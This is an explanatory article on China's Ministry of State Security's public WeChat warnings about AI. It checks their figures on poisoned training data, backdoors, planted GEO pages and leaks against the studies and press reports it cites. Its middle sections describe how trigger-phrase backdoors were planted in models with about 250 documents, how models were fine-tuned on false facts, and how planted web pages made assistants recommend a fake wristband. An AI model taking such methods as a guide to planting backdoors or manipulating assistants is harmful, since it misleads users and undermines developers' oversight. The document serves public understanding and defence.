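# China's Ministry of State Security and its public warnings on AI data poisoning and leaks

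## The ministry, its WeChat account and its warnings about AI

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency. Since the summer of 2023 it has also addressed the Chinese public directly through an account on WeChat, the messaging and publishing app of the Chinese company Tencent, where it posts short articles about threats to national security and what citizens should do about them. In 2025 and 2026 several of these articles dealt with artificial intelligence (AI): false or planted material in the data used to train AI models, the risks of foreign AI services, and secrets that leak through AI tools. The ministry uses these posts to inform the public and urge people to act, but they are not legal rules.

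The ministry runs intelligence work and a secret police, and it answers to the Communist Party's highest body for political and legal affairs, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Foreign readers easily confuse it with the similarly named Ministry of Public Security, which runs the ordinary police. 後藤 and 瀬戸 (2025), in *対外工作機関としての中国公安部* (roughly, "China's Ministry of Public Security as an agency for operations abroad"), compare the police ministry's structure to that of Japan's national and prefectural police. They add that observers also count it among China's counter-intelligence agencies, so the two ministries' work overlaps.

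### The account and its posts

The ministry opened its account on 31 July 2023 and published its first post the next day: "The entire society must mobilise against espionage!" According to The Star's *China’s spy agency takes to WeChat in espionage crackdown*, the account was meant to make the law better known, teach people what to look out for and give them an easy way to report it.

Journalists have offered different reasons for the stream of alerts that followed. Zhang, in *Resist temptations*, noted that the alerts came after China widened its security agencies' powers. AFP's *China warns public workers against 'showing off' state secrets online* (2025) pointed to cooling relations with the United States and other Western countries. These explanations can both be true. Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington,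 also cited the ministry's wish to look less opaque.

Purbrick put the number of posts at 269. The count seems to cover 2025 up to early November, when the study appeared, although Purbrick does not state the period. If so, the ministry published about six posts a week. It warned students against filming military airports for strangers, jobseekers against remote part-time work that serves as a front for military espionage, and households against smart TVs that carry illegal foreign broadcasts. It also warned about card games with "problematic maps". *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists translations of earlier posts on rare-earth secrets, hybrid seeds, weather data and people who talk down the Chinese economy. None of Purbrick's examples concerns AI, and the AI warnings are a small part of the ministry's very large output.

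The ministry's posts usually tell a story about a person the reader cannot identify. In one that Purbrick retells, an attractive travel blogger offers to pay "Xiaojie", a university student in Tibet, to film a list of places there. Xiaojie notices that some of them are next to military installations and calls the ministry's hotline, and investigators find that the blogger has approached more than 100 other people. In another of Purbrick's examples, a researcher named Zhang accepts paid consulting work from a spy after they meet on a tour of a foreign university, sells classified data and is arrested. Radio Free Asia's *How not to get seduced by foreign spies* (2025) retells the story of a man named Han, whose taste for luxury dragged him towards crime "like the claws of a demon".

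The warnings combine an anonymous case, a foreign threat, some advice and a call to report. The ministry has used AI to deliver them. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, described an AI-generated presenter in full ministry uniform who told the story of "Dong", an employee who sent shipping data abroad after a grievance over performance reviews. The presenter's badge number, 012339, contains the hotline number, 12339.

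Nobody outside the ministry can check such stories. These retellings give the characters a surname or a nickname but name no employer or court. The AI warnings only partly follow this pattern. Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025) reported that the ministry blamed hostile foreign forces in July 2025. Its warning a month later gave research figures but mentioned no spy, according to Zou's China Daily article *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (2025).

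### How a model takes in text

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or China's DeepSeek, learns by prediction. Its developers gather an enormous body of text, called the training data, and split it into fragments of about a word or less. The model receives a sequence of fragments and predicts the next one. An automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual next fragment, then slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to make the correct fragment more likely. After enough repetitions, those numbers hold the patterns of the language and much of what people have written in it.

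Nobody enters facts one at a time or reads all the text during training. Zhang Xi, a professor of cyberspace security in Beijing whom Zou interviewed, put the training data of one DeepSeek model at 14.8 trillion fragments, far too many for people to inspect. The prediction procedure also doesn't label statements as true or false. If many pages repeat an invented cure for diabetes, the model becomes more likely to repeat it too, unless the developers filter out those pages or correct the model afterwards.

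Many AI assistants can also search the web when a user asks a question. Software fetches a few pages and adds their text to the question, and the model writes its answer from both. This does not change the numbers inside the model. A false page can therefore mislead an assistant within hours of going online, but only while the search still finds it. A falsehood from the training data remains until the developers train the model further or replace it.

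Marketers exploit both routes through generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means publishing web content designed to make AI assistants mention or recommend something. datayuan's article *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, which calls for urgent action on AI "poisoning", describes how brands in China hire GEO firms to produce articles in bulk with AI and human writers, and how paid teams spread them through large numbers of social media accounts. Repetition across many sites can help, but search tools also rank pages by source and relevance, so the article oversimplifies when it claims that AI systems judge credibility by how often a statement occurs.

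Several terms for bad material recur in the warnings, and writers often use them loosely:

- *Data pollution* is the ministry's broad term for false, invented or biased material in training data, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. A careless blog post counts.
- *Data poisoning* is deliberate. Someone places material where a model will learn from it, in order to change the model's output. Chinese writers, datayuan among them, also use "poisoning" for web pages that fool an assistant's search, although in that case the model learns nothing.
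- A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker might slip in training examples that pair a rare phrase with a chosen answer. The model then behaves normally in every test that lacks the phrase.

The ministry has mostly used "backdoor" in its older sense of a concealed way into a device. On 21 July 2025 it warned of backdoors in foreign chips, smart devices and software, as Trivium China's *State security warns of “backdoors” in foreign tech products* (2025) recorded. According to Chinascope's summary, the ministry mentioned remote maintenance functions and software updates as possible ways in.

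The Chinese word *anquan* also causes difficulty because it covers both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually concerns harm that a system causes through its own errors or faulty aims, while AI security concerns protection against people who attack or misuse it. The ministry's Chinese name contains *anquan* too. Translators have to pick an English word each time, and Zou used both in a single sentence, with "security risks" in the first half and "AI safety" in the second. MLex's *China urges stronger security for AI models* (2025) called the ministry China's "top safety regulator". The double meaning of *anquan* probably explains this odd title for a spy agency.

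### The warnings and their dates

The ministry was writing about AI before its 2025 warnings. On 16 November 2023, the date given in Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it published a long article on how to deal with the technology's risks, which covered much of what it would later warn about. According to South China Morning Post's *China’s spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* (2023), the article's subjects included data leaks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, lost jobs, financial panic and autonomous weapons. The ministry also explained data poisoning as "adding malicious data into the training data of AI" and gave the example of a smart car that crashes as a result. According to Global Times, the ministry claimed in an October 2024 post on cyberattacks that foreign agencies were using AI for phishing, which means sending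 deceptive messages to trick people into giving up access or information.

From 2025 the warnings about AI came more often. Most of their dates are firm, but a few need a word of explanation.

The March 2025 warning concerned private deployment, which means running an AI model on an organisation's own servers instead of using a provider's online service. MLex reported the warning on 1 April. OECD's *Risks of Unprotected AI Large Models* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, collects Chinese headlines on the same subject from 26 March and gives the same figure as the warning, nearly 90 percent of servers without proper protection. The ministry therefore probably published the warning on or just before 26 March. The matching figure does not prove this, because the entry does not name the ministry and the Chinese security company Qianxin (2025) had already published a figure of 88.9 percent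 in February.

The date of the ministry's December 2025 warning, Friday the 26th, depends on *China Issues Warning Over Foreign AI Deepfakes Targeting National Security* (Singh, 2025), which reported on 28 December that the ministry had raised the alarm "on Friday".

In 2026, the ministry issued a manual on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. The exact day of issue remains unconfirmed. OpenClaw's icon resembles a lobster, and by March 2026 "raising lobsters" had become a craze in Chinese AI circles, with support from several city governments, according to Qi (2026) in *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent*.

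Trivium China's news digest dates the poisoning warning to 21 April 2026, and Global Times' *China’s state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026) was circulating on the 22nd. The date of the warning is slightly uncertain because OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), dated 20 April, describes a very similar story without naming the ministry. The Chinese press may therefore have had the story a day earlier.

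The June warning, the best documented, was about AI relay services, which pass users' requests to AI models, including foreign ones not offered in mainland China. A republished copy of the post, the Ministry of State Security's *AI Transfer Stations*, is dated 8 June, and Jiang (2026) covered it that evening in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*.

| Date | Subject of the warning | Source for the date |
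|---|---|---|
| March 2025, probably by the 26th | Poorly protected servers that run private AI models | MLex; OECD |
| 16 July 2025 | AI as a "hidden weapon" for disinformation and data theft | Global Times |
| 5 August 2025 | Polluted training data | Zou |
| 26 December 2025 | Deepfakes, data leaks and biased models | Singh |
| 2026, day unconfirmed | Manual on the AI agent OpenClaw | None firm |
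| 21 April 2026 | Data poisoning | Trivium China |
| 8 June 2026 | AI relay services | Ministry of State Security; Jiang |

In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, set out six major AI risks in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. This was a signed policy article, unlike the posts in the table.

### From WeChat to the foreign press

Few people outside China read the posts themselves. Chinese news media repeat them widely, and Purbrick suspects that this is coordinated, based on how other Chinese influence campaigns have worked. Foreign reporters then base their stories on the posts or the Chinese coverage, and other outlets rely on those stories.

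Several outlets carried the June 2026 warning in this way. Cover News, a Chinese outlet, republished the post. The newsletter Sinocism translated it into English with Claude, one of the American models whose popularity keeps the relay services in business. Jiang's report appeared in the South China Morning Post at ten that night, and The Star reprinted it two days later as *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). So far, these versions had kept most of the ministry's meaning. The ministry had called the market a "mixed bag" in which *some* services lacked qualifications and protection, and Jiang kept the distinction between legitimate and unreliable operators.

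At the end of the month, MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) treated the ministry's post as a sign that Beijing was widening its scrutiny from AI developers to the services between them and their users. That is a reasonable guess about policy, though the post itself was not a regulatory step. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* said in its headline that China "cracks down on Western models". A crackdown would mean closures, fines or arrests, whereas the ministry had advised developers to choose authorised platforms and take care with their data.

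Reports sometimes misidentify who issued a warning. Singh's report on the December 2025 warning first attributes it to the Ministry of State Security, then to "the foreign ministry". The report is also unclear about whose employees were at fault for a leak, so a hurried reader could conclude that the ministry had exposed its own files.

Press coverage distorted the August 2025 warning more than the others. On the day it appeared, MLex's *China's intelligence agency cites foreign threats in power bank, AI ecosystems* (2025) combined it with a post of 30 July in which the ministry had accused foreign spies of stealing data through shared power banks. The headline placed both under "foreign threats", although the ministry accused no foreign power in the China Daily and Global Times accounts of the AI warning. Later that month, *AI: from technology myth to security alarm* (Lan, 2025), in the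 Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, presented data poisoning as the risk at issue and defined it as a cyberattack by people who manipulate training data on purpose. This narrowed the ministry's complaint about data pollution, which can occur without an attacker, to deliberate attacks.

The most obvious error is in the Vientiane Times, a Laotian newspaper. Its reprint of a Global Times article, *China's Ministry of Public Security warns of cyber data pollution*, attributes the whole warning, including the WeChat account, to the police ministry. It is unclear whether Global Times, the news network that distributed the text or the Vientiane Times made the mistake. The reprint does include both figures that the Ministry of State Security gave for the effect of small amounts of false text. China Daily named the right ministry but printed only one of them.

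## The August 2025 warning about poisoned training data

On 5 August 2025 the ministry wrote that AI has three core elements: algorithms, computing power and data. According to Global Times, it said that training data varies widely in quality and often contains false information, fabricated content and biased views. It warned that compromised data can lead a model to make faulty decisions or even cause a system to fail.

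The post covered accidents as well as attacks. Chen (2025), in *AI也可能被"投毒"* ("AI can be 'poisoned' too"), gives the post's central passage in Chinese and quotes Dong Jiwei, head of a company's AI research institute. Dong said that data pollution sometimes comes from deliberate poisoning and sometimes from careless collection and checking. Shen Yang, a Tsinghua University professor, told Zou that even the deliberate cases were usually isolated acts rather than coordinated conspiracies.

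The ministry also warned of "recursive pollution", in which a model trained on false material writes false text, people publish it, and developers collect it from the web to train the next model. The ministry claimed that AI-generated content already far exceeds human-written content in volume, but neither Global Times nor Chen gives a source for this. It expected errors to compound from one generation of models to the next. The loop is plausible, but how fast errors build up depends on how much AI text developers filter out, and the ministry offered no measurement of that.

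The post then warned that polluted data could cause abnormal swings in financial markets, spread public panic, or lead to wrong diagnoses and promote pseudoscience. These were illustrations, and the press accounts describe no actual incident behind them. The ministry pointed to remedies under China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, namely a system for classifying and grading AI data. It also promised risk assessments and methodical data cleaning.

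### Where the 11.2 percent comes from

In Chen's Chinese text, harmful output "increases 11.2%" when 0.01 percent of the training data is false, and "rises 7.2%" when the share is 0.001 percent. The ministry attributed these figures only to "research".

The likely source is a study by Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, which AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises for American hospitals. The subject matches, and so does one of the numbers. The technology site TechSpot reports a result of "over 7 percent" at 0.001 percent contamination. It gives no result for 0.01 percent, so the origin of the 11.2 percent figure is unconfirmed.

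Alber and colleagues worked with The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for training. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5 percent of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write convincing medical misinformation and used it to replace 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant material in one field. Models trained on the altered collections produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

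The researchers then tested a smaller amount of misinformation. They report replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) with vaccine misinformation, in a sentence quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful content rose by 4.8 percent. The attack took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate.

The compromised models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem. Instruction tuning, a later round of training on example answers, did not repair the models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports that an outside check comparing the models' statements with a database of medical knowledge caught 91.9 percent of harmful answers, and that 81.3 percent of its alarms were correct.

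The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann's team at the NYU Langone medical centre poisoned a copy of a dataset and trained its own models on it. NYU Langone misleadingly describes the team as injecting misinformation into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". TechSpot's account shows that the attack on Llama 2 was only an estimate that it would take 40,000 articles and cost under 100 dollars.

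It is harder to tell what the ministry's percentages measure. The Chinese wording, read normally, means a relative rise. If a clean model gives harmful answers to 20 questions in 100, a relative rise of 11.2 percent would bring that to about 22, while a rise of 11.2 percentage points would bring it to about 31. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of all answers contained incorrect information, which is a level and not an increase. If TechSpot is right and the ministry took its number from the same result, the ministry presented a share of wrong answers as a rise in harmful ones. The researchers themselves describe the 4.8 percent as an increase, although the quoted sentence leaves unclear whether it is relative or in percentage points. It is also smaller than the ministry's 7.2 percent for the same level of contamination.

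Even with the right unit, the result would not support a claim about AI in general. The researchers measured medical harm, and according to the review, the 4.8 percent was a rise in harmful responses to adversarial prompts, which are questions designed to draw out bad answers. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, considers its reliance on a single training dataset a significant limitation. The false text was also concentrated on chosen topics, a condition the ministry dropped when it spoke of "false text" of any kind. The open web surely contains more than one false passage in ten thousand already, so if any falsehood counted, every model trained on web text would be past the ministry's threshold before any attack.

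The small percentages also represent large amounts of text. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that Zhang Xi mentioned to Zou, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 0.01 percent of that is 1.48 billion. The articles in the vaccine experiment averaged 500 tokens, so an attacker would need almost three million of them. Writing them would cost only about 7,400 dollars at the experiment's prices. Getting them onto websites, into a developer's collection and past its filters would be harder.

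### The 250-document study

That calculation assumes that an attacker needs a fixed *share* of the training data. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption for one type of attack, the backdoor (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

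Each of these documents began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the trigger to make the model produce gibberish. They measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. The same amount would be roughly one part in 35 million of DeepSeek-V3's training data, about 3,500 times less than the ministry's figure of 0.01 percent. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model that large.

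The implanted behaviour was very narrow, though. In smaller experiments, the team made a model switch from English to German, and used fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. None of these experiments taught a model a false belief, which is probably an important difference, because training data contains almost nothing that conflicts with a rare trigger phrase but a great deal of accurate text that contradicts a lie about vaccines. The 250-document result is therefore poor evidence for the ministry's claim about false content, but much better evidence for its later warning about backdoors.

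Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors persist through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They say they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

The study soon entered the Chinese debate, but with an error. *治理AI"投毒"需结合多方力量* ("Tackling AI 'poisoning' takes many forces"), an article in the Chinese edition of Global Times (Guo 2026), puts the largest poisoned model at 130 billion parameters, ten times the real figure. Chinese counts large numbers in units of 100 million, so 13 billion is written as "130" such units, and somebody probably added a zero. Liu Yan, a security expert at Qianxin, told Guo that an attacker would need only 250 "seemingly normal" articles. But the poisoned documents in the study's main experiment were mostly random gibberish,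 which a filter might well catch.

### False facts without a trigger

An October 2026 study comes closer to what worried the ministry. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. They also trained matching models on the true statements as controls. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the poisoned models favoured the false one in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases.

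Then they had the models play a game. A simple program held eight cards with city names, asked the model seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cards contained the capital, and picked the card that best fitted the answers. With the falsely trained models, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained ones. Other mistakes also increased. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, correct picks fell from 88.1 to 61.7 percent, and picks of the false capital accounted for less than half of that drop. A model can therefore state a falsehood almost every time it is asked but seldom act on it, and it can also make new errors that seem unrelated to the falsehood.

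In another test, Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced some form of legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts included claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Most of the questions never mentioned arson. Some of these answers repeated the story without the false number. However, the posts made up 1.76 percent of the added training text, 176 times the share in the ministry's warning.

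Tian and Rizoiu also show why such figures need a control group. One model lost 4.39 points on a broad knowledge test after training on false capitals, but it lost almost as much when trained on *true* capitals instead. Only the remaining 0.31 points could be attributed to the falsehoods, and that difference could easily be chance.

Zhang Xi gave Zou two more dramatic figures, with no control group and no source. In one study, he said, 5,000 fabricated medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73 percent. In another, three manipulated image frames made self-driving cars mistake pedestrians for garbage bags, with collision rates of 92 percent in tests. No study with either result has surfaced. The first figure means little without the total number of records and the original error rate. The second may not concern training data, because an attacker could also show manipulated images to a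 car already on the road. Neither figure should count as evidence until someone produces the studies.

### The April 2026 warning: planted pages and altered models

When the ministry returned to the subject on 21 April 2026, it had a much better example from that March, when state television's annual consumer-rights show exposed a commercial trade in AI "poisoning". According to datayuan, a trade newsletter, the show's staff invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 with absurd features, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level" battery life. They used a commercial generative engine optimization (GEO) system to generate dozens of fake reviews, customer comments and rankings, and spread them over news sites, blogs and social media. Within hours or days, several leading Chinese AI assistants were recommending the wristband, sometimes repeating the invented claims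 word for word.

Such services are cheap. The newsletter datayuan found GEO packages on sale for 6,000 or 7,800 yuan a year (very roughly 1,000 dollars), many with a promised ranking. It reports that complaints about fake products and services recommended by AI have grown by 47 percent since 2025, but names no source. It defends GEO itself, arguing that a company that publishes accurate information in a form AI systems can easily find is doing ordinary marketing.

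The ministry's new post described two methods. *你信任的AI可能已被"投毒"* ("The AI you trust may already have been 'poisoned'"), a state television report on the post, calls the first "data poisoning" (Wang, 2026). Operators use GEO tools to mass-produce fake product descriptions, reviews and hostile comparisons, which AI systems pick up "in training and retrieval". The ministry warned that, after repeated learning, a small amount of false content can become a "standard answer".

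This description doesn't distinguish training from web search. In the wristband test, the assistants almost certainly found the pages through search, because no developer retrains a leading model within hours over a few dozen new web pages. Xiao Xinguang, chairman of the Chinese security company Antiy, drew the same distinction when he spoke to Guo.

The two problems need different repairs. An operator who discovers the Apollo-9 pages can block them the same day, and a user who checks the linked sources may notice that they are all advertisements. Once a model has learned a falsehood in training, the operator has no single page to remove and often no source to show the user. However, a planted page only has to rank well for one question, which is easiest when the product is new or invented and no honest page competes with it. The wristband test therefore provides little evidence of how easily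 a marketer could change an assistant's answer about an established product such as aspirin. A developer could also later collect the planted pages, or AI answers based on them, for the next round of training, which would put the same falsehoods into the model itself.

The second method the ministry described was "model poisoning", in which someone plants a backdoor in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with a keyword or product category as the trigger. The post listed fine-tuning, plug-ins and tampered interfaces as ways to do this. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but a plug-in or tampered interface usually alters only what goes into the model or comes out of it, so a check of the weights would find nothing wrong. The attacker also needs access to the model or its software, not just to the web. According to datayuan, the consumer-rights show demonstrated only the planted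 pages.

The April post refers throughout to foreign enemies, which press accounts of the August post do not mention. The ministry warned that poisoning "may even involve espionage", that parts of the trade cross borders and that hostile forces abroad may use GEO to spread political rumours. These are statements about what could happen. The method would allow it, since an assistant that repeats a fake wristband review could also repeat a fake news story. But Wang's report contains no foreign case, and the television test documented a domestic advertising business.

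Other authorities also targeted data poisoning. In February 2026, before the show, the internet regulator had already included data poisoning and the abuse of GEO in a campaign against the misuse of AI, datayuan reports. On 23 April, two days after the ministry's post, the market regulator made AI poisoning and illegal AI advertising one of its priorities for the year. The ministry asked AI operators to check where their material comes from and keep it traceable, and asked consumers to distrust suspicious recommendations and report them.

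### What the national standard requires of training data

China already had more detailed requirements in its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, or *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which dates from April 2025 and took effect that November. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it supports the filing and registration of AI services with the authorities, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. The American editors of the English translation doubt how far anyone can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

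Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a ready-made dataset, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. It must repeat the check after collection, under the same limit. It must also draw on several sources for each language and keep records of where the data came from. The provider must filter all training data, and assessors then examine the result. At least 96 percent of items must be acceptable in a manual check of 4,000 or more, and at least 98 percent in an automated check of a larger sample.

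These limits are far too loose to catch the level of contamination the ministry warned about. The 5 percent threshold is 500 times the ministry's figure of 0.01 percent. If one item in 10,000 were poisoned, a manual sample of 4,000 would contain no poisoned items about two times in three. An assessor who did find one could still pass the data, because the rule allows up to 160 bad items in the sample.

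The standard's data limits apply only to "illegal and unhealthy" content, which covers 29 categories, including subversion, pornography, discrimination and breaches of copyright. One category is "false and harmful information," which would probably include a dangerous fake cure. Plain inaccuracy is in a separate category that the limits don't cover, so a provider could meet the 5 percent rule with a source full of harmless errors.

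A separate rule requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example through fine-tuning or "machine unlearning", which means training a model to lose something it has learned. This rule is better suited to the dangers in the April warning than any percentage limit, although Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that further training may weaken a backdoor only slowly.

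The standard defines training data as material that serves directly as input for training, which excludes web pages that an assistant only looks up while answering. The rules on sampling, filtering and records would therefore not have applied to the Apollo-9 pages unless a developer had also collected them to train a model. Providers must still watch for malicious input and work to reduce errors in their models' answers.

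## The warnings about foreign AI services and leaked secrets

The ministry's other AI warnings concern leaks. To poison a model, an attacker has to plant material where the model will pick it up, but a leak may require only a hurried employee. Staff paste secrets into online tools, organisations leave their own AI servers open to the internet, and providers expose customers' data by mistake. Relay services and AI agents can also read everything that passes through them. The ministry has warned about all of these risks, but the evidence it has given is very uneven.

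### Secrets pasted into online tools

The ministry warned about AI writing apps on 4 August 2024, well before its run of AI warnings in 2025. Guo Yuandan (2024) reported the post in the Chinese edition of Global Times. The post, an urgent alert about office tools, also covered file-transfer tools, work chat groups and apps that turn photographed pages into text. The ministry said some staff had typed classified material into AI writing apps to save time, assuming that a few extracts would do no harm. It claimed that such apps automatically collect what users type in order to learn from it, and that foreign spies can easily steal the data. The ministry named no employee, app or document.

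The advice is sound, but the explanation confuses storing a conversation with training a model on it. A language model does not learn while it answers. The provider usually keeps a copy of the conversation on its servers, and some providers later use such copies to train new models, often depending on the user's settings. Even then, a stranger could seldom get the model to reproduce a sentence that appeared only once among trillions of fragments of text, and would have to know roughly what to ask for.

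A spy would do much better to target the stored copy. Li Baisong, a technical expert at the security company Antiy, told Guo that a provider can see the files that pass through its service, a dishonest employee can look at them, and an intruder can take them. Li mentioned AI training only as something people worry providers might do with the data.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found one such store of conversations exposed online, according to Qianxin's magazine. It was a DeepSeek database with more than a million sensitive records, including users' prompts and the tokens that programs use to log in. DeepSeek took the database offline after Wiz told it. The data could be read without extracting it from a model. Because DeepSeek is Chinese, avoiding foreign AI services would not have protected users from this leak.

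The ministry described a more detailed case on 21 April 2025, although it involved a scanning app rather than a chatbot or a language model. In Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns against scanning apps* (2025), a government employee digitises confidential meeting minutes with an online scanning app, which automatically backs up the files to a cloud account. Attackers get into the account by trying password after password and find 127 classified documents that the employee has scanned over three years. The documents then spread on foreign social media.

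Each step in this story is ordinary and believable, and an average of three or four documents a month suggests a habit rather than a single lapse. But the ministry did not name the employee or the app, or point to the social media posts, which outsiders might then have found. The ending does not particularly suggest espionage, since an intelligence agency would normally keep quiet about documents it had stolen. The case mainly supports a warning about automatic backups and weak passwords, which matter just as much when an AI app stores the files.

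A better-documented case comes from the United States. According to Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026), Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, while acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal networks. Other staff at CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, could not open ChatGPT at the time, but Gottumukkala had asked for special permission.

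Four officials told Politico that none of the files was classified, though some were marked "for official use only". Automatic sensors flagged the uploads in August, and senior officials reviewed the possible damage, but their conclusions are unknown. CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission and that the use was "short-term and limited". It also said the use ended in mid-July, which conflicts with the officials' dates.

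The four officials Politico cites are anonymous, like the people in the ministry's stories. But the article names the person, the agency and the tool, so CISA could dispute it in public. Politico also wrote that OpenAI could use uploaded material to help answer other users' questions. The ministry made a similar claim about writing apps, and both claims leave out that the company would first have to train a model on the files and that the model would have to retain them. Nothing in Politico's account suggests that a foreign government obtained anything.

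### Private servers left open

DeepSeek made private deployment popular in China in early 2025 because anyone could download its models for free. Qianxin described government bodies and state-owned companies rushing to install them, and worried that these organizations were ignoring the risks.

Private deployment keeps information inside an organization only if outsiders cannot reach the server. The software that runs the model accepts requests at a network address. If an administrator exposes that address to the internet without setting a password, anyone who finds it can use the model. Such addresses are easy to find because automated scanners constantly check the internet for them.

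The ministry warned in March 2025 that nearly 90 percent of private servers lacked protection, often because of weak or missing passwords, MLex reported. Qianxin's 88.9 percent figure is probably the source. Qianxin wrote that the models were "running naked" on the internet, and the Chinese headlines that OECD collected in late March use the same expression. This supports the connection but doesn't prove it, because the expression is common slang for missing protection.

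The more serious problem is that Qianxin's percentage covers only servers that can be reached from the internet. It came from a platform that maps internet-connected equipment and cannot detect a model behind a company's firewall. Suppose 1,000 organisations run private models and 100 of these are reachable from outside. If 89 of the 100 have no password, a scan gives 89 percent, but only about 9 percent of all the private models are open to outsiders. The real proportions are unknown. If the ministry did use Qianxin's number, "nearly 90 percent" describes the servers that a scanner can detect and probably overstates the danger for private models as a whole. Qianxin, which sells security products, had used the same loose wording.

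Other researchers have confirmed that the underlying problem exists, and not only in China. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found widespread security flaws in models reachable from the internet, including unauthorized access and leaks of system information. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys then studied open-source models for 293 days. Criminals can easily take over the computers running these models for spam, phishing or disinformation, according to Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the same research, goes further and describes thousands of models as already exploited.

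An open server puts secrets at risk if it keeps past conversations, if its owner has connected it to internal documents, or if the owner has trained the model further on confidential material. Otherwise, an intruder who finds an unmodified copy of DeepSeek gains free computing power and a model that anyone can download. The owner may still get a large electricity bill or lose the service, and Qianxin warned that a visitor could delete the model's files. A count of servers without passwords does not show how many put secrets at risk.

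The ministry also warned in March that criminals could attack smart systems in factories, banks and power plants, according to Singh. An attacker could use an exposed chatbot to switch off a power plant only if the model was connected to the plant's controls or the AI server gave access to the rest of the network.

In its December 2025 warning, the ministry described a leak from an open AI system. According to Singh, employees used open-source AI software without proper protection, and someone at foreign internet addresses could view and download sensitive information without a password. Singh's wording is confusing, but the employees were probably not the ministry's own staff. Singh does not identify the organisation, the software or the documents.

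The mechanism is still plausible, given what scanners have found. The foreign addresses are weak evidence of who took the files, because criminals, researchers and spies can all rent servers abroad. Qianxin, for example, counted 2,650 domains imitating DeepSeek in about two months, and 60 percent of them led to addresses in the United States, which shows where the sites were hosted but not who ran them. Many of the sites existed to steal passwords, so a user could also give secrets away by typing them into a fake DeepSeek site.

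### A fault at a foreign provider

The "hidden weapon" warning of July 2025 concerned foreign AI more directly. As an example of a data breach, the ministry cited public reports about a foreign model whose users could see the titles of other active users' chats and, in some cases, their names and payment addresses. According to Global Times, the ministry blamed a malfunction in an open-source library, which is code that many programs use.

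The ministry did not name the model, but its description closely fits a fault in ChatGPT in March 2023. If that is the right match, the example was more than two years old when the ministry used it, and the leak was an accident. People saw the details of whoever else happened to be using the service, which would have been of little use to a spy with a particular target. The ministry said only that foreign intelligence agencies could exploit such information to recruit people.

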